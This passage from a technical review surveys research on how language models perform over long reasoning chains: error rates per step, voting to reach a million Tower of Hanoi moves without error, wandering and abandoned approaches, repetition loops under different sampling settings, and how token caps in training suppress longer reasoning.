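| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 | 1 in 450 or better |

*Step counts from Sinha and colleagues. The error rates count only mistakes that the model did not correct.*

A list can be added up in any order, so this is not a deep task in the sense that repeated squaring is. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices to multiply, which theorists believe to be more sequential. As with addition, models could handle substantially more when they wrote out their reasoning, and without it none could multiply even two matrices. Parallel attempts were a poor substitute for written reasoning in a related test on running sums, where one model improved only slightly when it used the same number of tokens to produce separate direct answers,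 followed by a vote. Sinha and colleagues present their results as observations about current models, not as built-in limits of transformers, though other researchers claim to find such a limit with permutation puzzles.

Later studies used different tasks, so their step counts are not directly comparable. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models written procedures made up of simple arithmetic steps, such as "add the last two results". Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. Average accuracy was 24 percentage points lower when a step could depend on results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest ones. Wrong arithmetic was only part of the problem, because the models also often skipped steps or gave no answer.

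These figures look much worse than GPT-5's 2,176 steps, but the average includes several weak models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Some procedures also multiply at every step, which can produce enormous numbers, so longer procedures may have harder steps as well as more of them. Stronger models also declined: gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, each lost more than 55 points between the shortest and longest procedures.

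In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a task that allows no shortcuts. MD5 turns a text into a 32-character code by scrambling four numbers through 64 rounds. The model called a separate program for each calculation but had to carry the four numbers from one call to the next across 196 calls. One miscopied digit would normally make the final code wrong.

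With the better of two providers hosting the model, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right. That is roughly one fatal mistake in 400 calls. Another 71 runs never produced a code, because the model got stuck or stopped early, or because the developers ended the run. The most common fresh mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong places after a round. In seven long runs, the model skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47, which random slips would not explain.

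The success rate collapsed when the model's context no longer included its reasoning from earlier calls. Moving the same text from the model's reasoning channel into its visible replies did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. Removing old reasoning may therefore protect a model from its past mistakes in one task but deprive it of information it needs in another.

### A million moves without an error

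A program can also divide the work so that no single chain of reasoning has to be long. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), solving the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model not trained for long reasoning.

In each call, the model received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the new positions. The program sent each request at least three times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other answer. It then used the accepted positions to write the next prompt.

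If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, a million moves would contain about a thousand errors. With a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of a flawless solution is 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a far longer puzzle would need only slightly more votes per move.

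As in von Neumann's scheme, the copies must fail independently. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times. The program also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and on some moves the model tended to make repeated errors. Even with this filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

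Splitting the work also removed self-conditioning, because no call contained a record of earlier mistakes. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. The computation still took over a million steps in sequence, but each step passed only the last move and the positions of the 20 disks to the next.

### Steps that voting cannot fix

The same method soon fails on Checker Jumping, even though that puzzle needs far fewer moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) supplied the strategy, used a separate call for each move, and measured the error rate at every point of the solution. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of 8% or less on every move. In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but a few were wrong more than half the time. These hard steps appeared for o4-mini at 12 checkers per side and for GPT-5.2 at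 15. Both models ran at low reasoning effort.

Voting lowers accuracy on a step where the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. If the right answer appears 40% of the time and the same wrong one 60%, requiring a three-vote lead selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead selects it 2% of the time. One such step is enough to spoil the whole solution, because a model call that receives only the current position cannot detect an earlier wrong move.

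On Checker Jumping, the models rarely chose a wrong move, but they made mistakes when writing out the board afterwards. With 13 checkers per side, o4-mini tended to omit one red checker from a long row of identical ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers or the spaces might prevent these mistakes, but they did not test this. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so a vote among several models might get some of them right.

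Their own solution, LEAD, gives the model slightly more context. When the model's answers for a move differ, the program has it predict the next eight moves instead of one, from both the current position and the previous one. The program keeps only the predictions that match the moves already accepted, then chooses the disputed move by a vote among them.

A model can be much more accurate on a hard step if it starts predicting a move or two earlier. On its hardest step with 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Recent correct moves can therefore raise a model's accuracy as much as past mistakes can lower it.

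With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers per side, while voting on isolated moves failed with more than 11. Each attempt at a 195-move solution used about 7 million tokens with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting.

### Finding a plan

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the method, and the model only had to apply it. The results show that failure on a long task can come from execution alone, and that a program that splits up the work can greatly reduce such failures. They give little evidence about whether a model can find a method. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made an illegal move after about four. At the error rates in Apple's Tower of Hanoi tests, slips would rarely ruin such a short solution, so the model probably had trouble working out what to do. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the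 models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

Meyerson and colleagues' method also requires someone to define the steps in advance, and the model must give the right answer to each step more often than any one wrong answer. An open mathematics problem has no predefined steps. Two good attempts may begin differently, so a vote between their first steps would mean little, and the progress so far may be much harder to summarize than the positions of 20 disks.

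The number of steps is uncertain when a model has to choose them itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the steps a task requires from the steps an agent takes, since repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. A run may therefore be long only because the agent kept failing. A long run may also not be difficult. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, runs exceed 20 million tokens, but the individual decisions are simple.

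Current models fail at many long tasks that involve both planning and execution. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 37 of 77. In one part of the test, where the agent has to reconstruct a piece of software, the tasks it solved took a median of 37 actions. This median can't be compared with GPT-5's 2,176 steps because one action can involve far more work than one addition.

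## Why do long chains wander or get stuck in loops?

A model that has to find its own method can fail without making a calculation error. It may drop a good approach too early, return to one it has already ruled out, or repeat the same sentence until it runs out of tokens.

### Wandering

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call a search wandering if it makes illegal moves, misjudges its current position, or repeats earlier steps without gaining information. They asked models to make 24 from the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, which has the solution 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before it succeeded. Alibaba's QwQ-32B alternated between two failed expressions 90 times and used up its token budget.

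Wandering does little harm on shallow problems and a lot on deep ones. Picture a search as a tree in which every decision has two branches, d levels deep, with m solutions at the ends. If q is the chance that the model doesn't overlook the branch it needs at each decision, its chance of finding at least one solution is

P(success) = 1 − (1 − qᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ

With ten solutions and a 5% chance of an oversight at each decision, the model succeeds almost always at depth 10, 57% of the time at depth 50, and only 6% of the time at depth 100. The formula assumes that the ten solutions are independent, although in a real tree they share branches, and that the model never returns to a branch it overlooked. But it explains how a model could look competent on short problems and then fail abruptly on longer ones.

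### Giving up on good approaches

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, introduced the term "underthinking" for abandoning a promising approach before working it out. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and a preview version of QwQ-32B, and used another language model to mark each switch between approaches. On problems from AIME 2024, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones on average and contained 418% more switches. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that premature switching was more common on harder problems and in wrong answers.

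In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, QwQ tried 25 approaches to a geometry problem. The first was sound, but the model abandoned it after 411 tokens, wrote about 7,270 more and ended with a guess. The paper's underthinking score is the share of a wrong answer's tokens that come after the first workable approach, here 95%.

Hard problems lead to both switching and wrong answers, so the averages don't show that switching does harm. The researchers therefore gave two other models the correct answer and asked whether each abandoned approach could have led to it. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one approach that passed this check. However, when the researchers tried the check on 55 approaches known to be wrong, 18% passed. If such mistakes are independent, a response with ten wrong approaches has an 87% chance of containing at least one that passes. The 70% figure is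 therefore weak evidence that the wrong responses had abandoned approaches that could have worked.

A better test is to discourage switching and see whether accuracy improves. During the first 600 tokens of each approach, Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively", dividing their odds by about 20. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1% for QwQ, from 61.4% to 64.1% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning, and from 73.8% to 74.8% for R1. R1 gained only one point even though it used fewer than half as many switching words, so most of its switches probably didn't cause its failures.

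Many switches are justified. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied logic grids, the Game of 24 and planning puzzles, where a program can check whether a correct solution is still reachable. They converted the chains of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, into trees of intermediate results and checked each step against the tree. Half of the switches flagged by keywords left a branch that could no longer succeed. A penalty on switching words also discourages these justified switches.

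The same trees show which failures are associated with wrong answers. Each odds ratio below compares the odds of a wrong answer in chains that contain a given failure with the odds in chains of the same length, on the same task, that don't contain it. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same with or without the failure.

| Failure | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Gives an answer that its own results or the task contradict | 10.1 |
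| Derives something its earlier results do not permit | 2.9 |
| Abandons a branch that could still succeed | 1.07 |
| Derives the same result again | 0.98 |

*Results for Qwen3-8B from Li and colleagues' ARBOR study.*

Abandoning a good branch mainly wastes tokens. The model typically spent 21% of its chain elsewhere before returning, but it usually still reached the answer. Comparing chains of equal length understates the harm, because a model that wastes a fifth of its tokens is more likely to run out on a hard problem. The underthinking label is also uncertain, since human reviewers confirmed only 32% of the cases the method flagged, not much better than the 27% for keywords.

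Dead ends may also reduce accuracy after the model has abandoned them. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured the share of a chain's steps that belong to abandoned branches. They sampled 16 chains per question from ten models and compared chains only with others on the same question. A lower share was associated with higher accuracy in all ten models, in both mathematics and science, and the share predicted accuracy more consistently than chain length did.

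When the researchers cut the failed branches out of wrong chains, accuracy rose substantially. Even on a single question, a chain may contain many dead ends because the model is already failing to solve it, but the discarded reasoning apparently also influences what the model writes next. Similarly, in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a wrong draft in the prompt made new solutions more like it.

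### Warning signs and training

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, looked for signs of trouble that a simple program can count. They analyzed 960 chains on AIME 2024 by a 4-billion-parameter model from Nvidia:

| Sign | Example | Wrong chains compared with correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | "let me try another way" | 4.1 to 4.3 times as common per chain |
| Recomputation | Working out the same number three or more times | 1.5 to 3 times as frequent at the same length, except in the longest chains |
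| Contradiction | "which is impossible" | Moderately more frequent at the same length |
| Hedging | "let me reconsider" | About equally frequent |

The other two signs were repeated passages and unusual length. The difference in abandonment looks the most striking, partly because abandonment is counted per chain and wrong chains are longer. Recomputation is better evidence because the gap remains among chains of similar length. But the comparison mixes different problems, and harder ones may require more recomputation.

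The researchers then trained the model to wander less, without penalizing the signs of wandering. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, every token in a wrong attempt gets the same negative credit, even in a part that found the right answer. Their method, DASH, finds the answers the model states along the way and splits the chain at those points. Each stretch gets positive credit if it leads to a correct answer and negative credit if it leads to a wrong one. The credit shrinks each time the model confirms the same correct answer again.

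DASH raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 58.1% to 59.5% when added to one standard training method and from 57.0% to 57.5% when added to another. With the first method, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. Two larger models gained 1.5 and 4.1 points on average.

Behavior changed much more than accuracy. In the version that reached 59.5%, abandonment fell by 41% and hedging by 14%, while average length stayed the same. Contradictions rose by 13%, which Lee and colleagues interpret as the model noticing more of its errors. Accuracy rose only 1.3 points despite the 41% drop in abandonment. This resembles the result for R1 and suggests that abandoning an approach is more often a symptom of difficulty than the cause of a wrong answer.

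Some of the gain from DASH training may come from the model finishing its answer before it runs out of tokens. On one AIME 2025 problem, the original model reached the correct answer, 279, several times but kept checking it until it ran out of tokens. After DASH training, the model checked the answer once and then gave it.

### Temperature and the rate of looping

Repetition was already a problem in early language models. Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2020, showing that models produced dull, repetitive text when decoding strongly favored the most probable tokens. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that severe looping returned with reasoning models.

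How often a model loops depends strongly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token. The program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 55% and 45%. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

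Pipis and colleagues gave open models the problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, sampled 20 chains per problem at each temperature, and allowed up to 30,000 tokens per chain. They count a chain as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. The test is this strict because when they lowered both numbers to 10, nearly all the additional chains they inspected were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

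| Model | Chains that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The two OpenThinker3 models learned from reasoning written by their teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the gap between 4% and 30% suggests errors in learning. Difficulty also matters, since the smaller student looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

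Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it.

### How loops start

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which imperfect learning can produce loops. One begins with a step that is hard to learn. Suppose the teacher moves forward with probability 1 − p and goes back to restate something with probability p. The student can easily learn to go back, but it can't tell the correct forward step from several others that look equally plausible. If there are n candidates, including the correct one, the best the student can do is to divide the probability evenly:

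- each forward step: (1 − p) ÷ n
- going back: p

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher moves forward with probability 0.7. The student splits that 0.7 evenly among five forward steps, so each has a probability of 0.14, while going back still has a probability of 0.3. At temperature 0, the teacher always moves forward, but the student always goes back, returns to the same point, and repeats the same choice indefinitely. Three forward candidates are enough to cause this loop, since each then has a probability of about 0.23, which is still below 0.3.

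The researchers reproduced the effect by training a small transformer on walks through a graph in which five paths lead away from a junction and only one reaches the goal. At temperature 0, the model reached the goal 5% of the time, whereas choosing a path at random would reach it 20% of the time.

A real chain followed a similar pattern. The smaller OpenThinker3 model was solving a probability problem about letters sorted into two-letter words, and it kept restating that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the chain just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from the student and the teacher at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained an insight needed for the solution, compared with one of the student's.

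Loops can also start when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the graph task, the training walks picked among the five paths with equal probability and tried again after each dead end. The trained model gave each path roughly the right probability, but its small errors stayed much the same from one visit to the next. The most probable path was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. At temperature 0, the model always took that path, so these small errors led it back to the same dead ends, and it reached the goal only 44% of the time. Adding a little randomness raised this to about 99%.

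Self-conditioning alone does not explain this, because the model's second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though the model had never acted on it. In a real chain, the equivalent is reaching a contradiction, starting again and making the same mistake, as OpenThinker3 did repeatedly on a problem about divisibility by 22.

Changing the training data removed the loops in this version of the task. When the training walks were slightly biased toward untried paths, the model reached the goal every time at temperature 0.

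### Why loops are hard to leave

Once a model has repeated itself a few times, it assigns a higher probability to repeating itself again. Like self-conditioning, this may come from learning to predict ordinary text. In the graph task, Pipis and colleagues made one in a thousand training examples an endless loop. The trained model behaved almost normally at first, but the longer it looped, the closer its probability of continuing came to 1.

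Common sampling settings can turn a very likely repetition into a certain one. Many programs use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, often 90%, and discards the rest. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that with a 90% threshold, if the next token of a loop has a probability of at least 90%, the model can't choose any other. If this holds at every position in the repeated text, it can't leave the loop. They had eleven small open models read passages repeated up to 200 times. Under top-p sampling, 71% to 100% of the passages had become inescapable by the last ten repetitions, compared with none without the cutoff.

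A higher temperature makes loops less likely to start, but whether it helps a model escape one depends on when the software discards unlikely tokens. If it does so before applying the temperature, as the popular program llama.cpp does by default, raising the temperature can't bring those tokens back.

A higher temperature also doesn't teach the model which step makes progress. When the training walks for the hard-to-learn graph task also included some wrong turns, the model reached the goal 72% of the time at a temperature of 1, but it wrote 67 tokens on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 25. When the model's errors were small but persistent, it wrote no more than a perfect learner would. Randomness therefore works well against small errors but only hides large ones. Real student models behave more like the model with large errors, since they still write much longer chains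 than their teachers at temperatures where looping has mostly disappeared.

Random sampling also seems to leave many loops of ideas in place. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured the share of failed chains on AIME 2025 that repeatedly resumed from a point the model had already found to be wrong. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 83% with greedy decoding to 48% with random sampling. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 52% to 38%.

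### Loops of meaning come first

A model may start repeating ideas well before it repeats itself word for word. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, sorted the model's internal states for each sentence into 200 groups. Before the text began to repeat, the states were already cycling through the same few groups. The wording varied, but the sentences kept expressing the same doubts and new attempts, often beginning with "Wait" or "But". Just before the loop, the model attended unusually strongly to such words. After the loop began, its attention shifted to the most recent text, which by then consisted of repetitions.

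To predict loops, the researchers used a simple classifier to score each sentence from these internal states, and kept a running total that rises when the scores stay above their normal level. Across eight models, an alarm based on this total caught 64% to 76% of coming loops, on average at least 1,300 tokens before the text began to repeat. It also went off in 24% to 34% of chains that never looped. These false alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If 1% of chains loop, and an alarm catches 74% of them with a 24% false-alarm rate, only about 3% of its alarms will be correct.

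### Penalties against repetition

Many programs discourage loops by lowering the scores of tokens already used. A fixed penalty often fails because a repeated token's score advantage can grow larger than the penalty. With a 90% top-p cutoff, a loop becomes inescapable once the probability of the next repeated token reaches 90%. Chen and Wang calculate that subtracting 3 from that token's score raises this threshold to 99.45%, but long loops can pass that level too.

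Stronger penalties can interfere with useful repetition, such as copying an equation from one line to the next. DRY, a widely used method, increases the penalty exponentially with the length of the repeated passage, and it lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 2.5 to 14.2 points. Chen and Wang's alternative counts how often the same continuation has followed the same text, so it doesn't penalize copying something once. This kept accuracy at its normal level, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs, such as lists and data records, looped until the token limit. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) also describes ordinary repetition penalties as unreliable, because their side effects vary with the model and the task.

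### Do current models still loop?

Small open models still loop, even at normal settings. Chen and Wang found loops in 21% of Qwen3-4B's structured outputs and 0% of its ordinary prose. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 16% and 7%. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* found loops in open models with up to 31 billion parameters.

Duan and colleagues also tested larger models on LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks designed to cause loops. Some require long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of digits, and others are recursive puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

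| Model, with thinking on | LoopBench: repeated digits | LoopBench: repeated statements | AIME 2025: all loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 18.6% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, retrained on R1's reasoning | 9.1% | 6.3% | 0% |
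| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 6.7% |

*Open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and closed models at their default settings. On AIME 2025, 3.3% is one problem in 30.*

The best closed models of 2025 almost never repeated statements, even on tasks chosen to provoke repetition, and they didn't loop at all on AIME. The few loops that did occur were mostly strings of digits in long calculations. The leading models of late 2026 may do better, but these figures can't show that.

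Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The disagreement is smaller when loops of repeated statements are separated from loops of repeated digits. In both the Qwen3 and R1-distilled families, larger models looped on statements less often but showed no consistent drop in digit loops. Training also makes a large difference at a fixed size, since the retrained Qwen3-8B looped about half as often as the standard version.

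Better training can make loops much rarer, but it may not eliminate them. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that for any model, however large, some problems may be hard enough to make it loop.

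## Can models reason well beyond the length they were trained on?

Training a model with a low token limit can make it worse at using a higher one. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) further trained a small reasoning model with a cap of 4,000 tokens. The trained model scored 34.8 percentage points higher than the original when both could write 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both could write 64,000. Some agents built on leading models keep improving up to tens of millions of tokens, but they may not be a counterexample, because an agent's budget usually covers many shorter stretches of reasoning rather than one long chain.

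### How a cap teaches

A model may stop benefiting from extra reasoning long before it fills its context window. *LEAPS* (2026) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, with thinking budgets from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The larger budgets made little difference.

The training cap is a different limit. It no longer applies after training, but it affects which habits training rewards.

GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another:

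credit = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two finish with the right answer and receive a reward of 1, while six reach the length cap and receive 0. Each finished attempt gets a credit of about +1.73, and each capped attempt gets about −0.58, even if it was a few lines from the right answer. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the short attempts more probable and those in the long attempts less probable.

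A token cap during training can penalize a large share of good reasoning. On DeepScaleR, a set of math problems for training, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B gets 77% of its attempts right with 64,000 tokens but finishes only 21% within 8,000. So at least 56% of its attempts reach a correct answer only after 8,000 tokens, and training with an 8,000-token cap would not reward them.

Models trained with a cap on reply length can end up writing replies far shorter than the cap. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with a cap of 1,024 tokens kept most of its replies under 256 tokens, while one trained with a cap of 2,048 wrote replies of lengths across the full range up to the cap.

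### Budget internalization

Zavidnyi and colleagues, most of them at JetBrains Research, used DeepScaleR to train three small models that could already reason at length: Qwen3.5-4B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. They set length caps that would cut off many of the models' attempts, repeated each training run three times, and tested the trained models on 60 AIME problems.

| Model and training cap | Change at the cap | Change at the largest budget | Average length at the largest budget |
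|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4,000 | +34.8 | −30.2 | 27,300 → 5,000 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8,000 | +42.4 | −24.6 | 27,300 → 6,200 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 1,000 | +10.9 | −24.8 | 6,900 → 1,100 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 2,000 | +14.8 | −20.6 | 6,900 → 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 1,000 | +23.3 | −25.4 | 6,100 → 1,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 2,000 | +12.6 | −13.1 | 6,100 → 2,000 |

*Percentage points relative to the original model at the same budget. The largest budget was 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the others.*

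Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization. Above the training cap, the original model's output keeps getting longer and more accurate, while the trained model's length and accuracy level off. The trained models hardly used the larger budget, and the originals overtook them. This isn't inverse scaling, because the trained models' accuracy didn't fall as the budget grew.

The same thing happened when the researchers replaced the math problems with 104 kinds of computer-generated puzzles. Qwen gained 31.1 points at 4,000 tokens but was 25.0 points behind at 64,000. Nemotron gained almost nothing at its cap but still fell 10.6 points behind at 16,000.

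The losses were smaller in science and programming. After math training with the 8,000-token cap, Qwen scored only 2.2 points below the original on GPQA Diamond and 1.0 below on LiveCodeBench with a 64,000-token budget. It also used far fewer tokens, averaging 4,560 instead of 11,150 on GPQA and 8,310 instead of 38,320 on LiveCodeBench. Nemotron gained 4.0 points on GPQA with its 2,000-token cap. The researchers suspect that these tasks often need less reasoning than the original models used.

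Some of the improvement at low budgets comes from finishing in time. The original Qwen almost never finished an AIME problem within 4,000 tokens. When the researchers stopped it there and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 0.6% to 9.4%. The trained model scored about 35%, so it had also learned to reach answers in fewer tokens. On GPQA, forcing an answer raised the original's accuracy from 4.0% to 60.3%, which suggests that its main problem on science questions at this budget was failing to stop.

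### Attempts to restore the lost accuracy

If the trained model merely stops too soon, making it continue should raise its accuracy. The researchers removed its final answer and added "Wait" to make it continue, repeating this up to four times. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, accuracy did not change on AIME and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. The researchers conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning, not just taught it to stop early.

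The test supports that conclusion only weakly. On AIME, the added words produced about 2,600 extra tokens, bringing the average to roughly 7,600, compared with 27,300 for the original model. A few "Waits" didn't restore the old behavior, but the test didn't measure the effect of another 20,000 tokens of real exploration.

Stating the budget in the prompt didn't help either. With a stated budget of 4,000 tokens, the original Qwen still wrote 23,400 on average, and its accuracy stayed at 76.1%. The researchers also trained a version with this statement in the prompt throughout training. It scored 38.3% with the statement and 52.2% without it, so removing the statement recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

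### What causes the loss

To find the cause, the researchers repeated Qwen's training with an 8,000-token cap and changed one part of the method at a time. They also tried fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples.

| Version | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Accuracy at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Standard training | 50.4% | 56.5% |
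| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| Harder problems | 43.3% | 54.6% |
| Cut-off attempts ignored | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Extra penalty close to the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Cut-off attempts made to answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Same weight for tokens in short and long attempts | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| Weak anchoring to the original model | 47.1% | 56.2% |
| Strong anchoring to the original model | 32.4% | 70.1% |
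| Fine-tuning on naturally short chains | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on cut-off chains | 18.5% | 40.4% |

*AIME results from Zavidnyi and colleagues, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.*

The effect of training depends heavily on how often the 8,000-token cap cuts attempts off. Before training, Qwen hit the cap on 24% of attempts at GSM8K, 79% at DeepScaleR and 99% at the hardest set. Training on GSM8K preserved most of Qwen's accuracy at 64,000 tokens but taught it much less about finishing hard problems quickly.

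Ignoring the cut-off attempts removed the penalty for them but recovered only 3.2 points at 64,000 tokens. This is probably because only attempts that finished within the cap earned a reward, so the model still learned only from short successes.

Forcing the model to answer when it reached the token cap during training almost eliminated the accuracy loss. The program ended the reasoning at the cap and allowed up to 120 more tokens for an answer. Long attempts could then earn a reward, which removed the pressure to finish early, but the model no longer learned to finish within 8,000 tokens. The evaluation didn't force answers in the same way, so it may understate how accurate this version would be at 8,000 tokens with forced answers.

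Anchoring penalizes the model for moving away from the original model's probabilities. A strong penalty preserved more of the old behavior but allowed less new behavior. The researchers had also suspected the standard formula, because it gives each token in a short correct attempt more credit than each token in a long one, but weighting tokens equally had little effect.

The fine-tuning experiments give the clearest evidence of the cause. Both used correct chains of at most about 4,000 tokens. In one experiment, the model had ended the chains by itself. In the other, a program had cut off longer chains and made the model answer, and the researchers kept the chains with correct answers. Training on the naturally short chains did not lower accuracy, and the apparent gain at 64,000 tokens is within the margin of error. Training on the cut-off chains lowered accuracy at that length by 38.4 points.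 The harm therefore comes from teaching a model to stop where it would normally have continued, rather than from the shortness of the examples.

None of the versions combined the full gain at 8,000 tokens with the original's accuracy at 64,000. Strong anchoring was a compromise, 23.2 points above the original at the lower budget and 8.6 below at the higher one. The researchers suggest training with several different caps and rewarding long successful attempts, but they haven't tested either. (Other recipes, such as e3, aim for length extrapolation directly.)

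*Concise-9B* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a larger model trained to reason concisely. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model solved 27 more problems from a hard set than its base model did, although the interval runs from 1 to 53. The two were level at 32,000 tokens, and the base model was ahead without a limit.

In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), Xue, Zhang and colleagues trained models with different token caps, then tested them all with a budget of 4,096 tokens. On problems like those in training, raising the cap above 256 tokens brought no clear improvement, but on unfamiliar problems, accuracy kept rising with the cap. A developer who tests only on familiar problems could therefore set the cap too low without noticing.

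Zavidnyi and colleagues tested only small models and one family of training algorithms, and they ran each variant only once. The original models had already learned to reason at length before the experiment, so the study shows that a low cap can suppress an existing ability but leaves open whether developers can train models to reason past a cap.

### Measuring improvement past the training limit

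Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, argues that some recent models keep improving when given computation per task well beyond what they used in training, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. In Tillman's view, the early reasoning models o1 and R1 lacked this ability, and laboratories began to master it only within the past twelve months, perhaps only in some subjects.

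*Reasoning Cache* (2026) defines extrapolation as any improvement above the training length cap. By that definition, Qwen extrapolated after standard training, because its accuracy rose from 50.4% at 8,000 tokens to 56.5% at 16,000. But it then stopped improving, so a useful measure also has to show how far beyond the cap accuracy keeps rising, and how fast.

Tillman starts from a training limit, N, chosen so that 99% of all training computation goes to tasks that use at most N each. A few unusually long attempts then don't raise the limit, since a model probably learns little from them. Two measures describe what happens beyond N:

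- **Ceiling:** the multiple of N at which performance stops rising.
- **Slope:** the gain beyond N as a fraction of the gain expected from the earlier trend.

If f is a curve fitted to performance below N, the slope p at a larger amount of computation C satisfies

performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

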